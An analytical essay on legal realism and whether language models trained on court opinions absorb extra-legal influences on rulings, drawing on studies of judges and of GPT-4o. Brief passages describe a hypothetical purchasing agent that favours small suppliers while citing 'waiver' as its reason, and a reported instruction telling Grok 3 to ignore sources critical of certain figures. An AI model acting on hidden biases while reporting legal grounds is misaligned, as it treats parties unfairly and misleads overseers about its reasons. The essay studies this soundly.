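# Whether language models absorb extra-legal factors from legal texts

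## What legal realists said moves judges, and how language models learn from legal text

Legal realism was a school of American legal thought, most active in the 1920s and 1930s, that explained judicial decisions largely by factors other than legal rules. Some leading realists were judges or practising lawyers. Realists held that a judge often reaches a result through a sense of fairness, a feel for the kind of dispute, a policy preference or a reaction to the people in the courtroom, and then justifies it in an opinion whose stated reasons are legal rules.

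Large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots and agents, learn from huge amounts of text, including court opinions, lawyers' briefs and legal scholarship. If the realists were right, many of the judges who wrote those opinions were influenced by things they did not write down. A model trained on the opinions might learn only the rules and how lawyers argue from them, or it might also learn the unstated influences, so that its answers to legal questions shift with a party's hardship or charm. The difference matters to anyone who wants to specify what an AI system should do by giving it laws, legal standards or law-like documents to follow, because those texts may bring with them habits of decision that nobody wrote into them.

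### The realist claim

The best-known account of judging by intuition is *The Judgment Intuitive* (Hutcheson, 1929), which Hutcheson wrote after eleven years as a federal trial judge in Texas. He said he decided plain cases more or less by rule of thumb. In a difficult case, he went through all the material, brooded over it and waited for a hunch, a sudden understanding of how the case should come out. He looked for legal categories to support the result only after the hunch came. Hutcheson wrote that a judge "really decides by feeling, and not by judgment" and that the reasoning appears afterwards, in the opinion.

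In one patent trial, Hutcheson announced from the bench that he would wait and see whether the device struck him as a true invention. It did, and he wrote an opinion with so much legal argument that both sides accepted it, including a lawyer who had shown only impatience at the talk of hunches. Hutcheson thought it right that judges work this way. He did not think it made them arbitrary, because the hunch comes after long study of the evidence and a judge who can find no category to support it will feel uncomfortable. Legal theorists still argue about how much credit such intuition deserves. Ralli (2025), in *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition*, treats it as a skill that directs a judge's attention and distinguishes five varieties.

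Hutcheson described how judges reach decisions through hunches, but he said little about where hunches come from. The lawyer Jerome Frank took up that question in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930). "Whatever produces the judge's hunches makes the law," he wrote. In Frank's account, legal rules suggest hunches and help a judge check them, but they are only one stimulus among many.

Frank borrowed an example from a study by a Professor Tulin. Courts in several states had to decide whether a drunk driver who ran someone down had committed "assault with intent to kill" or only reckless driving. Iowa's courts required an actual purpose to kill, while Georgia's accepted recklessness in place of intent. Georgia's penalty for reckless driving was far lighter than Iowa's, so a Georgia judge needed the more serious charge to punish a drunk driver as severely as an Iowa judge could for reckless driving.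 Actual punishments in the two groups of states were about the same, although the opinions seemed to disagree about the meaning of intent. Frank took this to mean that the judges started with the punishment they thought adequate and reasoned back to a definition of intent that allowed it.

Other writers had already pointed to judges' political, economic and moral prejudices. Frank found those categories too crude and thought that reactions peculiar to the individual judge often mattered more. A judge's past might have left him with a liking or dislike for blonde women, men with beards, Southerners, Italians or plumbers, and a witness's cough or twang might stir a memory. Such reactions affect what the judge hears, remembers and believes, and so they shape the facts to which any rule is later applied. In *Are Judges Human?* (1931), Frank described a case in which the Supreme Court had to find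 the facts itself. A sheriff was accused of aiding a lynch mob. The justices all read the same written testimony and agreed on the law, but five found his guilt clearly established and three saw no material evidence against him.

Karl Llewellyn, a law professor and probably the most influential of the realists, asked why experienced lawyers agree surprisingly often about how cases will come out, even though rules and precedents leave judges a good deal of room. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, trace his answer through his writings. Training and practice give lawyers a "situation sense", a perceptual ability to match a dispute to a situation type, which is a recurring pattern of facts that calls forth a typical response. On this view, legal argument matters because a good argument brings other lawyers to see the case as an instance of the right type.

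Llewellyn and Frank disagreed about how much judging depends on the individual judge. Frank noted that he and Hutcheson had far less faith than Llewellyn that this personal element could be reduced, and he attributed his own wing's scepticism to experience of trial courts. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter later condensed the realists' common ground into one narrower claim, that judges respond primarily to the facts of the case and only secondarily to legal rules and reasons.

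The disagreement affects what a language model could learn from legal opinions. A response that most judges share will recur across thousands of opinions, so a model may learn it, but one judge's dislike of beards will probably affect too few opinions for the model to pick up.

### Five kinds of factor in one late delivery

An invented dispute helps separate the possible influences. A wholesaler agrees to sell a cannery 40,000 glass jars for delivery by 1 June. One clause makes time "of the essence", which means the buyer may refuse a late delivery. A flood holds up the truck, the wholesaler's owner calls ahead to apologize, and the jars arrive on 4 June. The cannery does not need them until July, but the market price of jars has fallen by a third since the contract, so it refuses the delivery and buys cheaper jars elsewhere. The wholesaler then sues.

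Doctrinal factors are the grounds that the applicable law names, here the delivery date, the clause, and the precedents on late delivery. A judge who looks only at these will find for the cannery, whatever caused the delay and whoever the parties are. Such a decision is formalist, meaning that it follows the applicable rule or precedent and does not change with sympathy or legally irrelevant facts.

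A judge with long experience of commercial cases may recognize the situation type, a familiar pattern in which a buyer uses a trivial delay to escape a bargain that has turned out badly. The judge may also know that merchants ordinarily settle a three-day delay with a small discount. A judge needs no such experience to have a fairness intuition, which here is the feeling that the wholesaler did its best, that the cannery lost nothing by the delay, and that the whole loss should not fall on the party that behaved decently.

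Policy leanings are views about what courts ought to achieve in general. One judge may think that businesses should be held to the terms they sign, because certainty makes trade cheaper, while another may want courts to protect small suppliers against large customers. Because these leanings come from the judge rather than the dispute, two judges can read the same file and favor opposite outcomes. Personal traits, finally, are features of the people involved that have no bearing on a sale of jars, such as the race of the wholesaler's owner, an accent, or a likeable manner on the witness stand.

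### Why the border of "extra-legal" is disputed

An extra-legal factor is anything that influences a decision but that the applicable law does not name as a ground for it. In the jar dispute, the owner's race is plainly extra-legal and the delivery date plainly is not. Many other factors are harder to classify, because the law often uses terms that can be read to include them.

Llewellyn led the drafting of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every American state has adopted for the sale of goods. The Code requires the parties to a contract to act in good faith, which it defines to include reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. It also lets a court read a contract in light of trade custom. Courts have sometimes refused to let a buyer reject goods just because the market price had fallen. So a judge who finds for the wholesaler because the cannery behaved shabbily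 may be following a fairness intuition, applying the statute, or both, and an outsider could not easily tell which.

Other open-ended standards raise the same difficulty. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel 2025) reports the long-standing complaint that "reasonableness" lets judges pass off their own biases as common sense. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman 2026) describes a similar worry that when a contract is missing terms, a court may supply its own policy preferences and attribute them to the parties.

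Frank objected to drawing any line between legal and non-legal factors. Roscoe Pound, the leading legal academic of the day, had described discretion in judging as a "non-legal" or even "anti-legal" element. Frank replied that rules and discretion are too mixed in any actual decision to be separated, and that the label makes a necessary part of judging look improper. He had a point about the label, but without some line nobody can say what is wrong with a judge who rules against a man because of his accent.

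Kahan and colleagues distinguish values internal to law from values external to it. American antitrust law forbids any "restraint of trade", a phrase that means little until a judge decides what the prohibition is for. Justice William Douglas thought it should keep economic power dispersed, and Robert Bork, a professor and later a judge, thought it should serve consumer welfare. Each view fitted its holder's politics. Kahan and colleagues nonetheless count both as ordinary legal reasoning, because the statute requires some such theory and judges argue for theirs openly. Deciding an antitrust case by the litigants' religion, or by what would help a presidential candidate, would rely on values external to law.

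That distinction is workable, and it matters for experiments on both judges and models. If a decision changes when the facts become more sympathetic, the change is extra-legal only where the law does not allow sympathy to be considered. Some experiments on judges' sympathy for litigants are hard to interpret for this reason. A clean test needs a legal question to which the altered fact is irrelevant.

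### A test of ideology on sitting judges

Kahan and colleagues ran such a test, giving two problems of statutory interpretation to 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. In the first, the defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve, and participants had to decide whether this amounted to depositing "junk" or "debris". Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for migrants crossing illegally from Mexico, and half that they were construction workers building a border fence. In the second, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family-planning centre without knowing that a statute forbade it. Some participants read that the centre supported abortion rights, and others that it opposed them. These details made no difference to the legal questions, but the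 researchers expected them to matter a good deal to people with strong views on immigration and abortion.

They then estimated how much more likely participants were to find a violation when that finding suited their cultural outlook. Averaged over the two problems, the difference was 22 percentage points (±6) for the public, 12 (±14) for students, 2 (±14) for lawyers, and −5 (±12) for judges. Large majorities of the judges reached the same answer whichever version they read. Yet on the risks of climate change and of legalizing marijuana, the same judges divided along cultural lines much as the public did. The judges seem to have resisted the influence of their cultural outlook only when they were doing legal work.

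Kahan and colleagues read this as support for Llewellyn's situation sense. The result is good evidence against the cruder view that judges decide cases as politicians would, at least for problems like these. It does not exclude a small effect, because the judges' range runs up to plus 7 points. The data favoured no effect over a 5-point effect by a factor of only about 2.7, compared with a factor of 20 over a 10-point effect. The experiment also cannot easily separate situation sense from plain knowledge of the law. Law students learn very early that ignorance of the law is usually no excuse, and that rule largely decides the police officer's case.

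Frank would also have objected that the participants read short written summaries with the facts already settled. They had no witnesses to like or dislike, so the study left out the stage at which he thought personal reactions mattered most. Arbel and Hoffman, one of whom co-wrote the 2016 study, cite against it an experiment with real judges by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The realist claim is best treated as several claims with unequal support. The evidence from Kahan and colleagues weighs against the claim that policy leanings strongly influence trained judges, and is consistent with the claim that judges share a professional response to familiar situations. It mostly does not test whether fairness intuitions and personal traits affect decisions.

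### How a language model learns from legal text

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Software first cuts the training texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in a text, the model receives everything that comes before and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then looks at the token that actually follows and computes a penalty, the loss:

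loss = −log p(actual next token | preceding text)

Suppose an opinion in the jar dispute contains the words "the buyer's refusal of the jars was wrongful". A model that gave "wrongful" a probability of 0.25 after "was" has a loss of about 1.39 on that word (using natural logarithms), and one that gave it 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69. After each batch of text, training slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have lowered the loss. This repeats over trillions of tokens.

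That formula does not separate legal grounds from other clues. If courts tend to rule for the seller in opinions that mention a flood and an apologetic telephone call, a model that connects those details with "wrongful" will predict better than one that uses only the delivery clause, and training will favour the connection. This is the basic reason to suspect that models pick up more than doctrine. However, a factor that left no trace in the words cannot improve the prediction of words. A judge who writes the facts after reaching the result may also select them to fit, so facts that seem to have caused the decision may partly result from it.

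The legal corpus, meaning the legal material among a model's training texts, contains opinions, briefs, statutes, contracts and commentary such as law review articles. These differ in what they could teach a model. Briefs are partisan, and a good one tries to make the judge want to rule for the client before it supplies the precedents. Statutes and contracts state rules and terms with no outcome attached. Opinions connect facts with outcomes, but they are a lopsided sample of judging because, as Frank pointed out, most cases end in a trial court, where the judge usually writes no opinion. Commentary includes the realists' own books and articles, so the claim that judges decide by hunch may well be in a model's training texts. The legal corpus is a small part of what a large general model is trained on, and the rest includes novels, news reports and online arguments, which are also full of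 judgments about who treated whom unfairly.

A model that has only been pretrained continues documents. Given the facts of the jar dispute, it might produce a judgment, a law-school examination question or a newspaper story. In post-training, developers teach the model to answer requests, using examples of good responses, ratings of its answers by people or other models, and tasks whose results a program can check. They may reward it for following instructions closely, treating people alike or sounding sympathetic. Any of these could strengthen, weaken or mask a tendency learned in pretraining, so a finished model's behaviour does not directly reflect the text it was pretrained on.

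### Absorption, recognizing and acting

A model absorbs an extra-legal factor when training on legal text makes its own decisions depend on that factor. Knowing about the factor is not enough. Arbel draws a related contrast in negligence law between a model that can recite a textbook test and one that has learned the patterns by which people actually judge carelessness. Arbel compares the first to a student who has memorized the answer key and the second to one who has learned the formulas.

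Recognizing a factor is therefore different from acting on it. A model recognizes a factor if it can detect or describe it. For example, it may say that a court might favour the wholesaler because the cannery looks opportunistic, or it may explain what Hutcheson meant by a hunch. A model acts on a factor if its decisions change when only that factor changes. Either can occur without the other. A model might describe racial bias in the courts and still give the same ruling whatever the owner's race. It might also rule differently for owners of different races but cite only the delivery clause when asked why, much as a realist would expect a judge to do.

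Recognition shows up in a conversation. Acting shows up only in a comparison between versions of a case, and the versions have to go to separate sessions, because, as Arbel warns, a model that sees both can adjust its answers until they look consistent. For the jar dispute the changes might be these:

| Factor | What changes, with all else fixed | Does the law name it? |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrinal | The contract has no clause making time of the essence | Yes |
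| Situation type | The price of jars has risen instead of fallen | Partly, through trade custom and good faith |
| Fairness intuition | The truck was late because the wholesaler served a better-paying customer first | Partly, through good faith |
| Policy leaning | The cannery is a small family firm and the wholesaler a large corporation | No |
| Personal trait | The owner's name suggests a different race | No |

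The test in the policy row is the least direct because the leaning belongs to whoever decides the case. The researcher can only change which side that leaning would favour and see whether the ruling changes to match, as Kahan and colleagues did with the aid workers and the fence builders.

Even a clear change in the rulings would show only that a model acts on an extra-legal factor, not that it absorbed the factor from legal text. A model that favours the apologetic wholesaler may have learned to do so from judicial opinions, from novels, or from post-training that rewarded kindness. To trace the habit to legal text, a researcher would have to compare models that differ in the legal text they were trained on and in as little else as possible.

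## Three answers and the points on which they part

People who write about law and AI expect different results from such a comparison. Some expect a model trained on opinions to pick up whatever influenced the judges who wrote them. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues by contrast that opinions give only the official reasons for a ruling, so a model that learns from them will follow the rules more rigidly than judges do. Others attribute a model's leanings to the rest of the internet and to post-training, in which case the contents of the law reports hardly matter.

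Most of these writers did not address the question directly. They were writing about another subject, such as French alimony or the meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance policy, and stated a relevant premise in passing. Posner comes closest to a complete argument for one of the three answers. Parts of the other two have supporters, but nobody quoted below has defended either as a whole.

### The case for absorption

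The case for absorption starts from the realist view that judges respond mainly to the facts. *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (2020), a paper on software that forecasts rulings, quotes a suggestion that a wish to predict and control "like a science" may have driven legal realism. A lawyer who accepted the realist view would forecast a ruling by checking who won past cases with similar facts, and would treat the judges' reasoning as secondary.

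Pretraining puts a language model in much the same position, since it rewards any useful connection between facts and outcomes, legal or not.

Muhlenbach, Nguyen Phuoc and Sayn (2020) concluded in *Predicting Court Decisions for Alimony* that court decisions contain biases, and that models that learn from them should be expected to carry the same biases. They were writing about classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories, not language models. Their own classifier learned from a database of 5,453 French divorce decisions, 3,203 of which raised the question of alimony. They ranked the variables by how much each helped the program separate grants from refusals. The location of the court came first, with an importance score of 107, against 34 for the next variable, a request for a lump sum. French law is the same throughout the country, so location should have made no difference.

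That result is less striking than it looks, because scores of this kind tend to run high for variables with many possible values, and the data covered dozens of courts. When Muhlenbach and colleagues deleted the location, the program still sorted 99.89% of cases correctly, and they concluded that it did not need the extra-legal variable. They may be right, but it may also be that most of the cases were easy. In more than half of the usable cases, the spouses had already agreed on a sum, and judges approved over 99% of those agreements. The exercise does illustrate how a learner treats an extra-legal variable that is explicitly supplied. It also points to a difficulty peculiar to language models, because a developer who trains one on the full text of opinions cannot remove such a variable by deleting a column from a table, as Muhlenbach and colleagues did.

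The premise about text comes from the legal philosopher Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi, whose *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) argues that even if an AI system could accurately predict how a good judge would decide a case, its prediction would come from correlations between such things as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Ebrahimi Afrouzi means this as an objection to AI judges. But it also describes the mechanism a model would need to absorb extra-legal factors, because a correlation can help predict a decision without being legally relevant.

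Scale supports the argument. A lawyer reads some thousands of opinions in a career and will notice only the stronger patterns, but a model trained on millions can pick up patterns too faint for any reader to spot, even if no judge has ever admitted to them.

Neither Muhlenbach and colleagues nor Ebrahimi Afrouzi claims that a chatbot trained on law reports will favour an apologetic wholesaler. To reach that conclusion from their premises, one must also assume that the extra-legal factors that influenced judges left traces in the text, and that a model's tendency to predict rulings survives post-training and becomes a tendency to decide cases the same way.

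### Posner and the official story

Posner set out the opposing view on 16 April 2026 in his university's annual Ryerson Lecture. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he starts from the realist premise that judicial decisions depend on judgment, experience and social context as well as rules. Opinions present only the formal reasoning, which makes them the "official story" of law. A model learns from that story and has no access to the motives behind a ruling or to the institutions in which judges work, so it may reproduce the rhetoric of judging without the reality. Posner uses the term "paradox of the official story" for the gap between how courts justify their decisions and how they make them.

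Posner and Saran (2025) found in *Judge AI* that precedent strongly affected the rulings of OpenAI's GPT-4o in a simulated war-crimes appeal, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Sympathy did influence the federal judges who had decided the same case. "The AI was a formalist," Posner told an audience. Law students who took the same test ruled much as the model did.

The students help his argument because American law schools teach mostly from appellate opinions. A student and a model have therefore read much the same material, and neither has spent years watching defendants and witnesses. If reading the official account of decisions without that experience produces formalists, that would explain both results. But law schools also give good marks for applying the rule to the facts, and developers reward models for correct answers and for following instructions. Students and models might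 be formalists because of these rewards instead.

Posner is critical of formalism. He asked whether anyone would want law students to be judges, and he wants a human being to decide the cases that could go either way. So on his view, the danger of letting a model trained on legal texts decide cases is in what it fails to learn. A court that never bends a rule for a deserving party may apply the law more harshly than any real court does.

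The argument has a gap, because a model needs no access to judges' motives if it can learn which facts go with which results. An opinion leaves out the motives, but it usually includes a long account of the facts and always includes a result. Posner grants that AI platforms are remarkably good at identifying patterns across recurring fact scenarios, which he calls a core feature of legal reasoning. That ability is close to what Llewellyn meant by recognizing a situation type. A model that can identify such patterns might well learn how courts treat a sympathetic supplier, even though every opinion explains the result by doctrine.

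His best reply, which the law school's account does not attribute to him, is that judges also choose which facts to report and may choose them to suit the result. The facts stated in the opinion then fit the doctrine, and the doctrine yields the result. Anyone who learned about courts only from these opinions would reasonably conclude that courts follow rules.

One might also doubt Posner's starting premise. The judges whom Kahan and colleagues tested mostly reached the same answer whichever political side the facts favoured. If judges largely decide cases for the reasons they give in their opinions, a formalist model describes them fairly well. It would perhaps miss little by leaving out political outlook, and more by leaving out sympathy, if the war-crimes result holds up.

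### Leanings from outside the law

A model can also get fairness intuitions from sources other than judges. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, by Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, warns courts against relying on chatbots and describes the underlying models as trained on "vast swathes" of internet text. Arbel's simulated subjects reproduced lay judgments that differ from what textbooks teach, and Arbel thinks models learn these patterns from the same everyday discourse in which people form them. A model could then side with the apologetic wholesaler for the same reason most newspaper readers would.

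Post-training is the other outside source, and Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*. They write that a few dozen examples can be enough to teach a pretrained model to follow instructions politely. The examples come from a small number of academics, industry researchers and data workers abroad, and increasingly from other language models. Curl and colleagues conclude that post-training greatly alters the distribution of a model's responses.

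Some of the alteration is accidental. ChatGPT became known for using the word "delve" far more than most Americans do, and Curl and colleagues trace this to data workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is common in business English. Other influences are deliberate, and a developer can add them even after training. Observers found that xAI had instructed its Grok 3 model to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. The company blamed the instruction on one employee and withdrew it. On this account, the answers a judge gets from a model partly reflect the influence of the company that made it.

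They study what words ordinarily mean and do not address whether post-training makes a model more favorable to small businesses. But if a few workers' vocabulary can visibly affect a model, the workers' ideas of a fair answer might affect it too.

Disagreement between models supports the same conclusion. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner discusses an old dispute over whether a contract is a promise that a party ought to keep or an option either to perform or to pay damages. Rizner, who works for a legal software company, concludes that choosing a model is now "an exercise of legal judgment". Most court opinions are public, and the large developers presumably train on many of the same ones. If their models differ on whether breach is wrong, those shared opinions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. This inference is not conclusive, because models might learn both views from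 court opinions, and post-training might only determine which one a model expresses. The developer would then have picked one of the views, perhaps without meaning to.

The law professor Jonathan Choi, whom Arbel and Hoffman quote, adds that the legal judgments of language models are "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing, output processing methods, and choice of model". If a model's leaning changes with the wording of a question, it is hard to attribute that leaning to case law.

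The claim that legal text adds little is the weakest part of this answer. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) notes that pretraining datasets contain extensive collections of case law, legislation, patents and treatises. Even if these are a small share of the corpus, they can supply most of what a model learns about a narrow subject such as notice clauses, which fiction rarely covers. Arbel and Hoffman attribute about two-thirds of models' success at restoring missing contract terms to general expectations about how deals are put together, and a model probably learns many of those expectations from other contracts.

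Post-training could explain a formalist model, because developers reward consistency, or a sympathetic one, because they also reward warmth. Nobody can predict which to expect without knowing what a particular developer rewarded, and outsiders seldom know that. Kolt and colleagues point out that many of the leading reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during post-training, are not publicly available.

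### Late notice, in numbers

An invented example shows how much depends on details of the text. A standard supply contract requires a supplier who wants extra payment for unexpected costs to notify the buyer within ten days. Suppliers often miss the deadline and sue anyway. The law allows a court to excuse late notice if the buyer waived the deadline (gave up its right to insist on it).

Suppose the legal corpus contains 1,000 opinions on this point, 500 with small suppliers and 500 with large ones. Courts excused 350 of the small suppliers (70%) and 100 of the large ones (20%). Whenever a court excused late notice, its opinion said "waiver", and no opinion gave the supplier's size as a reason. Suppose too that buyers treated both groups alike, so that the difference owes nothing to actual waivers. (In real cases it might, because small firms often deal informally with their customers. Size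 would then partly stand in for a legal ground.)

The cost of predicting these rulings is the loss from the training formula, here with logarithms to base two, which gives an answer in bits. Predicting a fair coin costs one bit a toss. If a ruling goes one way with probability p, and the model has learned that probability correctly, the average loss is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A model that ignores supplier size can do no better than predict the pooled rate. Courts excused 450 of the 1,000 suppliers, so p is 0.45 and the loss is about 0.99 bits per case, barely below the 1 bit for a coin toss. A model that uses size predicts 70% for small suppliers, with a loss of 0.88 bits, and 20% for large ones, with a loss of 0.72 bits. There are equal numbers of each, so the average loss is about 0.80 bits. Using the extra-legal factor therefore lowers the loss by roughly 0.19 bits per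 case, which is the only reason training leads a model to absorb it.

The incentive disappears if the opinions never mention size or anything connected with it. The text then gives no way to tell the two groups apart, so 0.99 is the best any model can achieve, even with more training. But opinions rarely leave out every clue to size. One that omits the supplier's turnover may mention that the owner drove the delivery van. If such clues point to the right size in four cases out of five, suppliers who look small would have won 60% of the time, and suppliers who look large 30%.

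| What the opinion shows before the ruling | Chance of excuse the model learns | Average loss on the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing connected with size | 45% for everyone | 0.99 bits |
| A clue that is right four times in five | 60% or 30% | 0.93 bits |
| The supplier's size | 70% or 20% | 0.80 bits |

So a rather good clue recovers only about a third of the saving.

The example also tests the reply that judges tailor the facts. If every opinion excusing a supplier first recites that the buyer "had accepted late notice before without complaint", and no other opinion contains the phrase, then the ruling is certain after that sentence and the supplier's size adds nothing to the prediction. But the model also has to predict the sentence itself. If the opinion has already mentioned size, size helps there by exactly the same 0.19 bits. Tailoring therefore makes size useful earlier in the document.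 Size stops being useful only if the judge also leaves it out or mentions it after that finding.

A model that has learned all this, if asked to write opinions in new cases, will excuse about 70% of small suppliers and 20% of large ones, and it will write "waiver" each time it excuses one. A reader of any single opinion would see only official legal reasons and take the model for a formalist. Only a count of results by supplier size would show otherwise. The disparity might even be larger than in the courts' own record, because many users want the most probable answer rather than a randomly sampled one, and a program that always chooses the likelier ruling would excuse every small supplier and no large one.

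The saving of 0.19 bits is also tiny relative to the whole opinion. A model might need 10,000 bits to encode a document of 5,000 tokens, mostly for names, dates and turns of phrase. With a difference this small, training favors one set of parameters over another only weakly. Whether a real model learns the pattern presumably depends on how often it recurs and on whether similar patterns elsewhere in the corpus reinforce it.

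The wording of an instruction can also change the model's answer. Suppose the user adds "apply the rule strictly", and the corpus also contains opinions on late bids for public contracts in which courts say they will apply the deadline strictly and then excuse nobody. Because the instruction resembles those opinions, the model may now refuse large and small suppliers alike. It has still learned the pattern in the notice cases, and a less severe wording might bring it back. A researcher who tested only the strict wording would miss that pattern and report that the model is formalist.

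The instruction could also fail, because judges who excuse small suppliers may write that they are applying the rule strictly and then find a waiver. If enough of them did so, the phrase would lead the model to draw on opinions that still treat small suppliers more leniently than large ones. Posner and Saran tried to prompt GPT-4o to rule more like a human judge, without success. Their result is consistent with a model that never learned to respond to sympathy or with one that did but needed a different prompt.

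### Five questions

A model can absorb a factor only if the opinions contain some trace of it, and Posner's argument is strongest where they contain none. A party's size or race may show in the narrative, but pressure from politicians or a higher court may leave little mark. The judge's name is usually printed on the opinion, and Muhlenbach and colleagues cite research that predicted trial outcomes fairly well from judges' surnames alone. A general model's training data isn't sorted by judge, but *The Judge Variable* (2025) makes the judge's identity as visible as possible. It describes training a separate model on each identified judge's past rulings and another on similar cases from many judges, then comparing their answers on the same case.

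Training may not extract every pattern visible in the texts, because some may be too faint or too rare to learn. Evidence that a model has information about a factor can also mislead. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) could read all 26 factors in a standard catalogue of trade-secret disputes from models' internal activity, but a program that only looked at words and word pairs did almost as well. Those were doctrinal factors that the passages spelled out, and an unstated factor should be harder to find.

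Absorption and the official story differ on whether the factor changes a model's decisions, so they predict opposite results for any experiment that varies only how sympathetic a party is. A null result would favour Posner's description of models as formalists, but it would not confirm his explanation, because the factor may have been invisible in the opinions, visible but never learned, or learned in pretraining and then suppressed by post-training or the prompt.

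A change in the rulings would not show where the leaning came from, and the possible sources overlap. Kolt and colleagues note that the original constitution for Anthropic's Claude, a list of principles used in its post-training, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on Apple's terms of service. Legal text can therefore shape a model both as text it learns to predict and as a standard for grading its answers.

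Nay (2022), in *Law Informs Code*, makes the hopeful case for using law to specify to AI systems what people want. Nay argues that law, if properly parsed, is the most legitimate statement of a society's values that a computer can use, and that a court opinion can ultimately settle what the law means. He grants that law partly reflects who held political power. If models absorb extra-legal factors, what they learn from court opinions also reflects whom the judges felt sorry for. Kolt and colleagues treat compliance with law as a lower bound on good behaviour and accept that law will sometimes be an incomplete guide. They list the method of interpretation among the things a designer must decide, with formalism as one option and purposivism, which reads a rule in light of its aim, as another. That assumes the system will follow the designer's choice. A purchasing agent told to apply the ten-day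 notice clause as written might treat every supplier alike, or it might excuse the small ones and report a waiver.

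## What opinions, briefs and commentary reveal about unstated reasons

An unstated reason may leave only a slight trace in a text, such as a choice of adjective or a fact that the judge would have left out had the case gone the other way. Opinions, briefs and commentary differ considerably in how much they reveal about these reasons.

### Opinions written to fit a result

The war-crimes appeal that Posner and Saran gave to GPT-4o came from an earlier experiment on judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had 32 US federal judges each spend 55 minutes on the case, and varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the share of judges who affirmed the lower court's ruling differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted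 that the precedent would have the stronger effect.

The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other points of law and policy, but did not mention the defendant's characteristics. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few judges, but anyone who read only the written reasons would conclude that the judges had disagreed about the law. Eric Posner's argument about the "official story" assumes that opinions generally leave out extra-legal influences in this way.

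Experiments with serving Chinese judges produced similar evidence. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) confirmed that extra-legal factors could influence the judges, then examined how the judges justified the results. They conclude that judges "rarely reveal their real reasoning" when they know a factor should not have counted, and may instead use a range of legal techniques to defend the decision.

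A judge can do this without writing anything false. *Rhetorical Stratagems in Judicial Opinions*, a catalogue of judges' persuasive devices, includes "selective recitation", in which a judge chooses facts or frames issues so that readers are already inclined to agree with the conclusion. This breaks no rule of judicial ethics. In the jar dispute, a judge who has decided for the wholesaler will probably mention the flood, the apologetic call and the fall in the price of jars, while one who has decided for the cannery can write only that the goods arrived three days late.

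When judges mention a fact selectively, they can make an extra-legal factor look more influential than it was. Suppose courts in the late-notice example now excuse 45% of the 500 small suppliers and 45% of the 500 large ones. Judges mention that a supplier is a small family firm in 80% of the opinions that excuse one and in only 40% of the opinions that refuse one. They never comment on the size of a large supplier. Of the 290 opinions that mention a small firm, 180 (62%) excuse the late notice, compared with 270 (38%) of the other 710. A model trained on these opinions would learn to favor suppliers described as small, although size did not affect the judges' decisions.

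Writing an opinion can also influence the decision, however. In one experiment in Liu (2016), *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, Chinese judges read about a poor man who hit someone with his motorcycle while rushing his pregnant wife to hospital. The victim spent 56 days in hospital, and the law required the man to pay more than he could easily afford. Some judges gave their verdict before writing their reasons, and others wrote their reasons first. Those who wrote first were more inclined to follow the law. Liu (2018), *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias*, reports a similar result for judges whom the experiment had primed to dislike a defendant. Writing reasons before deciding reduced the effect of that dislike, as did a compulsory period of deliberation. Delegating the writing, much as American judges delegate drafting to their law clerks, strengthened the bias.

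The stated reasons in some opinions helped produce the result, and a model that learns from those opinions learns something true about the decision. The text alone doesn't show which opinions these are. Clerks also draft opinions, so a telling choice of words may be the clerk's rather than the judge's.

Judges also differ from country to country in what they are willing to put in writing. Gao and Wu (2025), in *The Dual Tales of Moralizing Courts*, searched Chinese civil judgments from 2001 to 2018 for 18 morality-related keywords that the Communist Party had endorsed. They found extra-legal moralizing across many regions, levels of court and subjects. A model trained on such judgments would not need to infer that Chinese courts care about virtue, because the judges say so openly. However, moralizing in a judgment may be as much a performance as citing precedent.

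### What briefs and commentary say openly

In the jar dispute, the wholesaler's brief would open with the flood and the telephone call, and the cannery's would open with the clause both parties signed. Lu and Chen (2025), in *Motivated reasoning in the field*, note that in the US federal courts of appeals, the parties file their briefs before the court assigns the judges. The lawyers therefore have to write for judges in general, so a large collection of briefs records what lawyers think will persuade a typical judge.

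A brief asks for a ruling but does not record whether its arguments persuaded the court. The ruling is in a separate document, which may be far from the brief in the training data or missing from it. Each side also files a brief, so appeals to sympathy for a hard-pressed supplier appear in lost cases as well as won ones. Researchers who connect briefs with rulings can learn about the judges. *Stop Removing Stopwords* (Dickinson, 2026), a paper on how scholars prepare legal text for analysis, cites work by Feldman and Menounou that recovered the preferences of Supreme Court justices from briefs.

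Commentary often names extra-legal factors that opinions leave unstated. Lu and Chen open their article with a newspaper interview that Richard Posner gave in 2017 on retiring as a federal appeals judge. He said he paid very little attention to legal rules. He thought a judge should first "forget about the law" and ask how to resolve the dispute sensibly, then check whether a recent Supreme Court precedent or some other legal obstacle stood in the way. He added that such obstacles were often extremely easy to get around.

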